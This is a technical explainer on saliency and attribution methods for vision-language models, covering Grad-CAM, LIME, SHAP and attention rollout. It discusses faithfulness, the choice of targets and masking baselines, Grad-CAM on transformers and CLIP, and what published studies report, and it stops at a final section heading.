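# Saliency and attribution methods for vision-language models: Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and attention rollout

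## What a heat map says about a vision-language model

Saliency and attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model's input contributed to one output. In a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and returns a matching score or generated text, the parts are regions of the image and words of the prompt. These estimates usually appear as a heat map over the image, also called a saliency map, with the warmest colours on the regions that contributed most. Developers use these maps to look for models that rely on the wrong parts of the input. A radiologist might want one to check which part of a scan a generated finding came from.

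Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and attention rollout are four well-known saliency and attribution methods. Their maps look alike, but the values in them measure different things. Understanding what they measure requires a rough idea of how a vision-language model produces its output. For example, a photograph might show two dogs, and when a user asks "How many dogs are there?" the model answers "Two".

### From the photograph to the answer

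A generative VLM, which produces text, first divides the photograph into equal squares called patches. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, for example, gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) that describes the patch and some of its surroundings. A smaller network then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL, this step also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 1,024 patches become 256 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a heat map with one score per visual token cannot show finer detail than that.

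The language model receives the visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. Every position in this sequence has its own vector, and each layer of the model adds to that vector without overwriting it:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention step adds, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what an additional small network adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

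Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ that it may read offers a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, sets how much of $v_j$ position $i$ takes in. The weights of one position add up to 1. Each layer runs several such operations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. One head may link the word "dogs" to the patches that show dogs while another only looks at the preceding word. For 256 visual tokens and six tokens of question, every head in every layer produces a table of 262 by 262 weights, its attention matrix.

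In most generative VLMs, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. If the image comes first, the visual tokens contain no information about the question, and the model combines the two at the positions of the question's words. The last position matters most because the model predicts the next token from its vector. It multiplies that vector by an output matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then uses a softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities. If "Two" had a logit of 9, "Three" 7 and "One" 6, and all other tokens were negligible, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model picks "Two", appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until it picks a token that ends the answer. A model that reasons at length before answering repeats this hundreds or thousands of times before it produces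 the word the user cares about.

The gradient of the logit for "Two" with respect to a number in the model (a pixel value, an entry in a patch vector, an attention weight) is how fast the logit would change if that number changed very slightly. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass then computes all these gradients together.

Some current models don't follow this simple sequence. Qwen3-VL takes visual features from several layers of its vision encoder and injects them into several layers of the language model. This mechanism is called DeepStack, and IBM's Granite models have a variant of it. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the designs. In Qwen3-VL, the later injections use the same grid of visual tokens as the first, whereas the original DeepStack adds higher-resolution crops, with four times as many tokens for a square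 photograph. Information about the dogs can therefore enter the language model at several depths, and a method that follows only the visual tokens at the bottom layer may miss part of what the photograph contributed.

### Models that return only a score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a dual encoder. One network turns the whole image into a single vector $u$, another turns the text into a single vector $w$, and the output is their cosine similarity:

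$$s = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

Given the photograph and the question about the dogs, CLIP would return only a score for how well the question fits the photograph as a caption, with no next token and no answer. To count the dogs with CLIP, one must score several captions ("a photo of one dog", "a photo of two dogs", "a photo of three dogs") and take the highest. The quantity to explain is then the winning caption's score, or its lead over the runner-up.

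The two networks exchange no information before the final comparison, so the attention weights inside the image encoder are the same whatever the caption. A map specific to the caption "two dogs" therefore requires a method that uses the similarity score.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

In both types of model, an attribution is a score for one part of the input with respect to one chosen output, the target. Call the parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the target $f(x)$, which might be the logit for "Two" or CLIP's similarity. An attribution method returns scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the scores for the image parts make up the map. The logits for "Two" and "Three" can have quite different maps on the same photograph.

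*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people want from an explanation and often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights what a person expects to see is plausible, but it is faithful only if the output depends on what it highlights.

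A heat map can look right to a person without being faithful to the model. For example, a model might have learned from its training text that "two" is a good guess for a question about "dogs" in the plural, and give that answer for almost any photograph. In the photograph of two dogs, the word "dogs" may still draw attention to the patches that show them, and the attention heads may copy information from those patches into the residual stream, but that information hardly changes the logit for "Two". An attention map would highlight both dogs, and it would look right because a person who counts dogs looks at dogs. Yet if a third dog were added to the photograph, the model would still answer "Two". A faithful map would be nearly blank over the image and would attribute the answer to the words of the question. A careless plot could still hide this, because plotting software often rescales the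 scores so that the largest one is red, however small it is.

A vision-language model can detect visual evidence that does not decide its answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, had models fill the blank in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, a model may fill in "volleyball", while the image shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball. They selected cases where a model kept its wrong text-only answer after being given the image, then asked it directly whether the correct thing was visible. Across four models, the reply was right in 64% to 93% of these cases.

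Memorised facts can have the same effect as wording. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of well-known animals. Five leading models of the time, which had counted perfectly on unaltered pictures, gave the right number for only 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. The image still matters here, because recognising the animal triggers the memorised number. A heat map that highlights the whole dog could therefore be faithful and still mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the model had counted legs.

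It is less clear whether an attention map reveals the failure. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which attention lands on the right region but the generated text gets the attribute wrong. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) ran a test similar to that of Vo and colleagues on 16 models. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal counts to 49.5% on altered ones, and the models attended less to the counted parts when they gave the biased answer. Attention may therefore partly reflect the problem, though a dimmer patch on a single map is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Attention is a poor general signal of reliability. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), two measures of the structure of visual attention had correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 with whether the answer was correct.

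How often models answer without using the image depends heavily on the questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images from six widely used benchmarks without telling the models, and four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open-weight models on 540 images, and they answered 40–69% of the ordinary questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and questions, but neither shows what a given model did with a given photograph. A user can easily test that by asking the question again with no photograph attached. If the model gives "Two" much the same probability, there is very little for a heat map of the photograph to explain.

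Faithfulness is harder to establish than plausibility, which researchers can assess by showing people the map. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Three families of method

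Gradient methods work backwards from the target score. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. It weights the model's features at some layer by the gradient of the target score, and regions where strongly weighted features are active appear warm on the map. The user needs the model's weights and the ability to run a backward pass, so gradient methods don't work on models available only through a company's interface. A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change. If the probability of "Two" is already close to 100%, its gradient can be near zero everywhere, even though removing a dog would change the answer.

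Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin demonstrated on text and image classifiers in 2016, hides random sets of regions, records the target score each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in 2017 for predictive models in general. It treats the parts of the input as players in a game and uses a rule from game theory to divide the payoff among them. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they can be used on closed models. Probabilities are more useful than the answer alone, because the answer can stay "Two" while its probability falls. *AnswerMap* (2026), which promotes its own perturbation method, includes maps of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made through the public interface using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of an answer. The paper also describes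 a weakness of the simplest variant, which hides one region at a time. A region scores zero if the rest of the image makes up for its absence, as when one dog's tail is hidden but two dogs are still plainly visible.

Attention methods use the attention weights that the model already computes. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for language models, averages the heads in each layer, accounts for the residual stream and combines the layers into one estimate of how much each input token feeds into a given position. It needs the attention matrices from every layer but no backward pass. In practice this again means running the model on one's own machine, often with faster attention software switched off because it does not keep the matrices. Rollout also does not use the target score, so at the position where the model predicts its answer, the map for "Two" is the same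 as the map for "Three". *AnswerMap* objects to attention maps because nothing ties the weights to the final answer. Some later methods address this objection by multiplying attention weights by gradients, which makes them both attention and gradient methods.

### What researchers have used

The most systematic count of how often these methods are used is in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), which reviewed 55 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2020 and January 2024. Attention-based explanations were the most common, appearing in 34.6% of the papers that used an explanation algorithm. Many of these papers just plotted the last layer's attention weights or an average over heads, and some did not say how they had combined the heads. The review names only one study that used LIME (on rumours in social media), two that used SHAP and three that used Grad-CAM.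 The study closest to the dog example used SHAP on questions about pathology images, scoring both the image regions and the words of the question.

These figures reflect habit and convenience more than merit. Kibria and colleagues included only papers on attention-based models, which favours attention as the explanation method, and some of those models handle only language. The period they covered also ends before most of today's generative VLMs appeared.

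Of the 81 evaluations of explanations counted in the review, 47 were qualitative, which mostly meant that researchers looked at some examples and judged them by intuition, knowledge of the field or comparison with another model. Looking at a map and finding it sensible tests plausibility. The review lists another 18 papers under faithfulness, but in several of these, researchers scored a model's written explanations by their overlap with explanations written by people, which also tests plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

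## Choosing the output, the input parts and the blank input

Anyone who makes a heat map has to choose which number to explain, which parts of the input to score, and what to put in place of a removed part. Each choice can change the map, but people often make them without noticing because software has defaults for all three. The appendix to *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) is a good example of how to report them. The study explained the logit of the model's predicted next token and scored individual tokens. It replaced the photograph with a black image and the user's words with padding (a filler token), and left the fixed tokens of the prompt template unchanged.

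### One answer, or one answer rather than another

Suppose the model looks at the photograph of two dogs and gives "Two" a probability of 0.80. Someone masks one of the dogs and runs the model again, and the probability falls to 0.20. A common score for the masked region is the drop in log-probability:

$$\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.20 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

This score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A fall from 0.08 to 0.02 would also give 1.39, even though "Two" was never a likely answer. The starting probability should therefore appear next to the map.

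The log-probability of "Two" is the output to explain when the question is why the model chose this token out of the whole vocabulary. It equals the logit of "Two" minus a term that depends on the logits of all tokens, so it can fall either because the logit of "Two" fell or because the logit of "One" rose. The raw logit measures only the model's support for "Two" itself. It can rise by the same amount as the logits of "One" and "Three", for instance because the word "many" in the question calls for a number, and this doesn't affect the choice between them.

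Explaining that choice requires a contrast as the target, such as the logit of "Two" minus the logit of "Three". This difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the term that depends on the whole vocabulary cancels out. Suppose "One" and "Three" each had a probability of 0.10 before the masking, and 0.75 and 0.05 after it. The contrast between "Two" and "One" then falls from 2.08 to −1.32, a drop of 3.40, while the contrast between "Two" and "Three" falls from 2.08 to 1.39, a drop of 0.69. The masked dog therefore mattered much more for "two rather than one" than for "two rather than three", which the single score of 1.39 does not show.

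*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed why this matters for models that write text. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and an ordinary attribution map usually assigns the highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. "From" explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would fit after it equally well. When Yin and Neubig explained why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the highest score moved to "dog", and for "barking" rather than "walking" it moved to "stop". They also tested pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, where they knew which earlier word should decide the outcome. Contrastive maps matched those known words better overall, while ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. These tests used only text, but generative VLMs also choose their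 words from a large vocabulary.

With CLIP, a map of the similarity score for "two dogs" shows what in the photograph fits the caption. It may look much like the map for "one dog", since both captions mention dogs. The contrastive target here is one caption's score minus the other's.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) arranges such questions along two axes. The first is the reference frame. The answer to "Why dog?" includes everything that supports the label, which may be fur, four legs and a tail. The answer to "Why dog rather than cat?" leaves out whatever the two animals share and might include only the muzzle. The second axis is granularity. "Why husky?" concerns one class, while "Why dog?" concerns a whole group of them. For methods without a built-in way to answer group questions, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues added up the scores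 of all the classes in the group and explained the sum. Adding up scores is also useful when a VLM could answer "Two", "two" or "2", because a drop in the score of one spelling may only mean that the model switched to another.

Elisha and colleagues then tested maps on four image classifiers by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels in steps and recording how the class probabilities changed. On the test that contrasts two classes, using ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and SHAP scored 15.9, where higher is better. On a vision transformer, a network that uses attention between patches, Grad-CAM scored 12.5 and rollout 14.7. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four authors had helped to develop, scored highest on both networks, at 25.1 and 20.1. The tests used gradient-based variants of SHAP and rollout, so the results don't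 carry over to the plain versions. Elisha and colleagues also concluded that groups of classes are easier to explain than single classes, because scores on the group tests were mostly higher. That is weak evidence, since each test has its own formula and scale.

A map for a named class may not be specific to that class. *CASE* (2025) compared the top-ranked regions for different labels on the same image, using five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks. Most of the methods failed to distinguish between competing classes, even when the classes had little in common.

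### Answers longer than one word

If the model answers "There are two dogs on the lawn", a single token is no longer the obvious target. Masking a dog and letting the model answer again doesn't help much, because it may now write "I can see one dog", and the two sentences have no shared sequence of tokens to compare. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing. They keep the original answer, feed it back to the model together with the altered photograph, and record the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. For a span of tokens $S$ and a masked region $R$, the score is

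$$\Delta_R(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \left[ \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x_{-R}, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $x$ is the full input, $x_{-R}$ is the input without the region, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $y_t$. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, used this sum to score individual steps of a model's reasoning. It answers the question "What made this whole passage likely?" Long passages tend to have larger sums, so Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens when they compared altered inputs. Teacher forcing can also hide a dependence on the image: if the fixed text already contains "I count two dogs", the final "Two" may stay likely with both dogs masked.

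Most tokens in a sentence depend very little on the picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight VLM, who had painted a picture, and it answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They then blurred the picture completely and measured the probability of each token in the same answer. Words such as "was" and "by" kept nearly the same probability because grammar was enough to predict them. So did "ardo", "V" and "inci", because each follows from the earlier pieces of the name. A heat map for such a token has almost nothing to explain, and including the token in the target only dilutes the effect of the words that do depend on the image.

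Xing and colleagues explained only the tokens whose log-probability fell by more than a threshold when they blurred the image. Compared with explaining the whole sentence, this raised the insertion score from 0.784 to 0.811 on one benchmark but made almost no difference on another. The insertion score is high when restoring a map's top-ranked regions to a blank image quickly restores the answer. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) applied a similar filter in one of its evaluations, counting only tokens whose logits moved by more than 0.2 when the whole image was masked. *DEX-AR* (2026) instead uses gradients to give less weight to tokens that depend less on the image.

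Xing and colleagues always filter out the first token because it often just sets up the sentence, but in a one-word answer the first token is the answer. Filtering can also make a response look more dependent on the image than it was, because it removes words from the target that the model predicted from language patterns rather than from the image. Anyone who publishes such a map should report the share of tokens they dropped.

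### How finely to divide the input

The photograph of the dogs has 262,144 pixels but only 256 visual tokens. A gradient method can score every pixel in one backward pass. A method that masks one part at a time would need a forward pass for each pixel, and masking a single pixel would rarely change the output measurably.

Even visual tokens can be too small to mask one at a time. Suppose one dog covers 20 of them, and masking any single token lowers the probability of "Two" only from 0.80 to 0.79, because the rest of the dog is still visible. Each token scores about 0.013, and the 20 scores add up to 0.25, whereas masking the whole dog at once gives 1.39. Scoring the tokens individually misses most of the effect. *AnswerMap* describes this weakness in methods that hide one region at a time.

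LIME usually divides an image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixels follow visible edges better than square patches do, but a spotted dog may break into several pieces and a brown dog may merge with a brown sofa. Kang and colleagues used features from a separate vision model, DINOv3, to group visual tokens into object-like regions, typically 16 to 128 per image. Testing these regions takes far fewer forward passes than testing 256 tokens separately, and a region such as "the dog on the left" is easier to interpret than a single token.

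Scoring whole regions loses detail. A score for the whole dog can't show whether the model used its head or its tail, and if one part of a region supports the answer while another counts against it, their effects can cancel out. If both dogs fall into one region, masking it can't show what each dog contributed. Kang and colleagues recover some of the detail by spreading each region's score over its patches according to DINOv3's attention. The pattern inside a region then comes from DINOv3, and nobody has measured whether the VLM depended on it. Object-shaped regions also make a map look sensible whatever the scores are, since even random scores would colour in whole dogs and trees.

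Words of the prompt can also be input parts, but ranking them together with visual tokens can push the image out of the top ranks. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model correctly counted two dogs in a multiple-choice question, yet two existing methods ranked no image patch among the top ten tokens, which were mostly option letters, punctuation and words of the question. This can happen when the image's contribution is spread over many tokens. If the image contributes 2.56 in total, spread evenly over 256 tokens, each gets 0.01, and a single word with 0.10 outranks them all.

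The paper's own method, VTRACE, replaces all the image tokens with padding, then all the prompt's words, then both. It uses the resulting drops in log-probability to set the image's share of the total score. With this and other changes, seven patches entered the top ten for the dog question. The rescaling alone had a smaller effect, raising the average insertion score for images and text together from 0.602 to 0.610 across six benchmarks. It doesn't change the order of the patches, so someone who only wants a map of the image can skip it.

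### What to put in place of a missing part

Removing a word from a sentence is easy, but most image models can't accept a photograph with a hole in it, so something has to fill the space. This filler is called the baseline, and the common choices are black, grey, the region's mean colour, noise and blur.

None of these is neutral. Black squares are rare in training photographs, so a masked photograph may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and the squares themselves can affect the output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, depending on which patches were missing. With a quarter of the image masked, its predictions across many photographs were largely unrelated to the content. They also made LIME explanations with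 eight fill colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random regions would. After they retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, masking changed its predictions much less often.

Elisha and colleagues, however, got similar results whether they used black, blur or inpainting, which fills the gap with generated content. The two findings are compatible because Elisha and colleagues compared average scores across many images, and a ranking of methods can stay the same while individual maps change. The result from Jain and colleagues matters more to someone interpreting a single photograph's map.

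Transformers can avoid the need for a fill colour. Jain and colleagues dropped the missing patches from the input of a vision transformer, which then kept its original prediction far more often than ResNet-50 did. In generative VLMs, Kang and colleagues block attention instead. They set the attention scores for a region's visual tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head of the language model, so that the softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero. The tokens around a dog may still carry traces of it, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so Kang and colleagues go too far in saying that this cleanly removes the region's influence. Dropping the patches before the encoder would prevent this.

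Blur disturbs the model less than black squares do, but it also removes less information. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that classifiers still recognised blurred or greyed-out objects about three times as often as objects that an inpainting model had painted over. Xing and colleagues nevertheless got better insertion scores with blur (0.811 on one benchmark) than with noise (0.696) or an all-zero image (0.644). Insertion starts from a blank image, so these scores aren't an independent test of which filler is best.

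*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of inpainting. It changes only the step in which LIME hides superpixels. Its version, LILI, fills the gaps with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network, and can enlarge each mask by a few pixels. The enlargement matters because a thin rim of the object often remains at the edge of a superpixel. In one photograph, LaMa reconstructed three rose hips from such traces, and they disappeared only when the mask was wider.

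The experiment compared LILI with ordinary LIME, which fills each superpixel with its mean colour, and with LIME-G, an earlier version by Agarwal and Nguyen that uses an older inpainting network. All three methods explained the same ImageNet classifier, InceptionV3.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Explanation score, best mask setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
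| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The first row compares 50,000 altered images with 10,000 real ones, using the features an InceptionV3 network extracts from them. LILI's images were much the closest to real photographs, but the older inpainting network did worse than plain colour, so inpainting does not guarantee realism. The explanation score is based on whether the classifier still recognises a photograph cropped to the smallest rectangle around a map's top-ranked regions. On 100 images, LILI scored about 0.19 better than LIME, a small difference given how much scores varied between images (the middle half spanned about 1.1). LIME-G also scored slightly better than LIME despite its less realistic images, which suggests that realism and explanation quality are only loosely connected. In one photograph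 of a plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first and eight different fixed fills did not, but this is a single chosen example. The study did not test a VLM.

For the photograph of two dogs, the meaning of the 1.39 depends on the filler. If it came from replacing one dog with lawn, the model received a complete photograph of one dog, and the score measures how much less likely "Two" would be if the second dog had not been there. Part of the drop comes from new evidence, because an empty lawn supports "One". If the same region is black, the score measures how much less likely "Two" is when that region is hidden. The plural "dogs" in the prompt might lead the model to infer that another dog is behind the black patch, and a patch shaped exactly like a dog might count as a dog. The probability might then fall only to 0.50, for a score of 0.47. Both scores would be correct measurements, but a person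 checking whether the model counts dogs would want the first, provided that they had looked at the inpainted photograph and found no dog in it.

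## Making a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM was originally applied to convolutional networks, where the features it weights are channels. Small filters slide over the image, and each produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each location. Late in the network, one channel might respond to fur and another to grass. Adding up the weighted channels gives a single grid, which becomes the heat map.

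### The two formulas

Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $u$ and column $v$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and let $f$ be the target score. The weight of a channel is the average gradient of the target over all its locations:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u=1}^{H} \sum_{v=1}^{W} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with every negative value set to zero by a function called ReLU:

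$$M = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k w_k A^k \right)$$

Suppose the grid has only four locations and the network has two channels:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the four gradients in the first channel are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is 0.5. If the gradients in the second channel average −0.2, the map is

$$\text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.6 \\ 1.0 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1.0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

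Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, so the left half looks warm and the right half looks empty. The top right cell had the second-largest absolute value before the ReLU, but it counted against the target, so on the finished map it looks the same as a cell that had no effect. Reversing the sign of the target makes this cell visible. The weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map shows 0.6 and 0.2 on the right and nothing on the left. When the target is a contrast, such as the logit of "Two" minus the logit of "Three", the reversed map shows what favoured "Three", so it is worth making both maps.

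These formulas suit convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 because each channel's gradient is the same at every location of the last grid, so averaging it loses nothing. To get the logit $f$, the network averages each channel over all locations, multiplies each average by a fixed number $c_k$ for the class, and adds the results to a constant $b$. The gradient is therefore $c_k/HW$ at every location. Before the ReLU, the cells of the map add up to $f - b$, so the map divides the logit, apart from the constant, among the locations of the last grid. However, each of those locations already draws on a large part of the photograph.

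Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to vision-language models in their original paper. They explained the log-probability of a caption for image captioning and the score of an answer for visual question answering. The image networks in those models were convolutional, so the formulas needed no change.

### What a transformer leaves open

A vision transformer has a list of vectors, one per patch, instead of such channels. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the tensors (arrays of numbers) inside a layer that could replace $A$.

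| Tensor | What it holds | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering the attention step | One vector per patch | Earlier layers have already mixed the patches |
| Attention matrix of a head | How much each token takes from every other token | It has rows and columns of tokens but no channels |
| Output of a head | For each token, a mixture of other tokens' value vectors | Much of a patch's vector comes from elsewhere in the image |
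| Normalised tokens entering the small network after attention | One vector per patch, after this layer's mixing | Weaker link to the patch's own location |
| Output of that small network | What it adds to each vector | Weaker link to the patch's own location |
| Residual stream after the layer | The running sum for each patch | Weaker link to the patch's own location |

When a tensor has one vector per patch, Grad-CAM usually treats each entry of the vector as a channel and the list of patches as the grid. Vectors of 768 numbers therefore give 768 channels.

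Many vision transformers also put a class token in front of the patches and compute their output from its final vector. This token does not correspond to any part of the photograph, so the user has to remove it before turning the list back into a grid. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 patch scores, which fill a grid of 14 by 14 row by row. If the model lists the patches in a different order, such as keeping the four patches of each two-by-two block together, this procedure scrambles the map.

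The class token also complicates the weights. One option is to average the gradients over the patches, as in the original formula, and another is to use the gradient at the class token alone:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial F_{\text{class},k}}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of the vector for patch $i$, and $N$ is the number of patches. After the last layer's attention step, the patch vectors can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are exactly zero. Averaging these gradients gives a blank map, however much the output depended on the image.

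If the tensor comes from attention heads, the user must also decide whether to combine the heads before or after the ReLU. Suppose one head gives a patch a score of 2 and another gives it −3. Adding the scores first gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

Wall and colleagues made these maps for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a single photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Six tensors, two ways of weighting and twelve layers already give 144 maps. Some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer, but Wall and colleagues don't claim that any of the choices is right. Anyone who tries several settings and publishes the best-looking map is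 also selecting for plausibility.

### What published papers report

In the same study, Wall and colleagues audited how researchers describe Grad-CAM on transformers. In April 2026, they searched Google Scholar and kept about 550 papers from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. They read the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer, 54 of which concerned vision-language models.

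Only 26 of the 175 papers (15%) justified their version of the method or said which earlier transformer version they followed. Another 101 (58%) cited only the original paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 18 cited a transformer version without saying that they used it, 17 cited only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam, and 13 cited nothing for the method.

These counts cover citations and justifications, so they don't show how often each setting is missing. A paper in the largest group may still name the layer it used. The audit also didn't test whether the maps were faithful, which a full description doesn't guarantee. But a reader needs to know which tensor a warm region came from to understand what it means, and most of these papers don't clearly show where to find that information. In 135 of the papers, the maps served only as illustrations. In 23, the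 researchers built the maps into a larger system, for example to choose which parts of an image to segment. An unstated setting can then change the system's results as well as the map.

### Grad-CAM on CLIP

Some CLIP-type models have a convolutional image encoder, and for these only the target in the original formulas needs to change. In *SurgXBench*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the formulas to three models trained on surgical videos. They wrote a set of captions, such as "The grasper is in the image", and chose the one most similar to the video frame. They then computed the gradient of that caption's similarity score with respect to a late convolutional layer, and continued as above.

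For CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer, CLIP-ES and CLIP as RNN, two of the methods that Wall and colleagues describe, use the normalised tokens that enter the last layer's attention step. This avoids the blank map because the patches can still influence the class token through that last attention step. For such models, Cheng and colleagues instead used gradient-weighted attention, which is in the same family as attention rollout.

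CLIP-ES also changes the target. It compares several captions, applies a softmax to their scores, and explains the resulting probability of one caption. With only two captions, whose scores are $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the gradient of the first caption's probability $s_1$ is

$$\nabla s_1 = s_1 (1 - s_1) \left( \nabla Y_1 - \nabla Y_2 \right)$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is the gradient of the contrast $Y_1 - Y_2$, so features that support both captions equally cancel out. With more captions, the contrast is between $Y_1$ and the average of all the captions' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The list of captions is therefore part of the target, and the description of the map should include it.

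In an appendix, CLIP-ES compares two ways of computing the image's vector. Averaging the patch tokens gave maps that covered objects more completely, while using the class token gave sharper maps that left parts out. Covering the whole object matters for segmentation, the purpose of CLIP-ES, but not for explaining a model's score. If a CLIP model computes its similarity from the class token, averaging the patches produces a different score, so the resulting map does not explain the one the user saw.

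A map of a single caption's similarity has another weakness. On a photograph of a dog, the map for "cat" may highlight the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, explain this with the geometry of the text vectors. If $t_{\text{dog}}$ and $t_{\text{cat}}$ are the vectors of the two captions, both of length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; t_{\text{dog}} + r$$

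where $r$ is the part of the "cat" vector that is perpendicular to the "dog" vector. CLIP's similarity is linear in the text vector, so before the ReLU the Grad-CAM maps have the same relation: the map for "cat" equals $\cos\theta$ times the map for "dog", plus a map for $r$. The shared part is rarely small. Across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, Bilgiç and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.59 and a minimum of about 0.10.

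Such a map may well be faithful, although Bilgiç and colleagues call it a hallucination. CLIP's score for "cat" depends partly on features the two captions share, such as fur and ears, and the dog has them. The map misleads because people read it as showing where the cat is. Contrasting "cat" with "dog" tends to remove the problem, since the dog's features then count against "cat" and the ReLU leaves them blank. Bilgiç and colleagues instead subtract from the "cat" vector everything it shares with a chosen set of other captions before computing the map. This also changes the target, because the remaining vector no longer represents the caption the user gave the model.

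### Models in which words attend to patches

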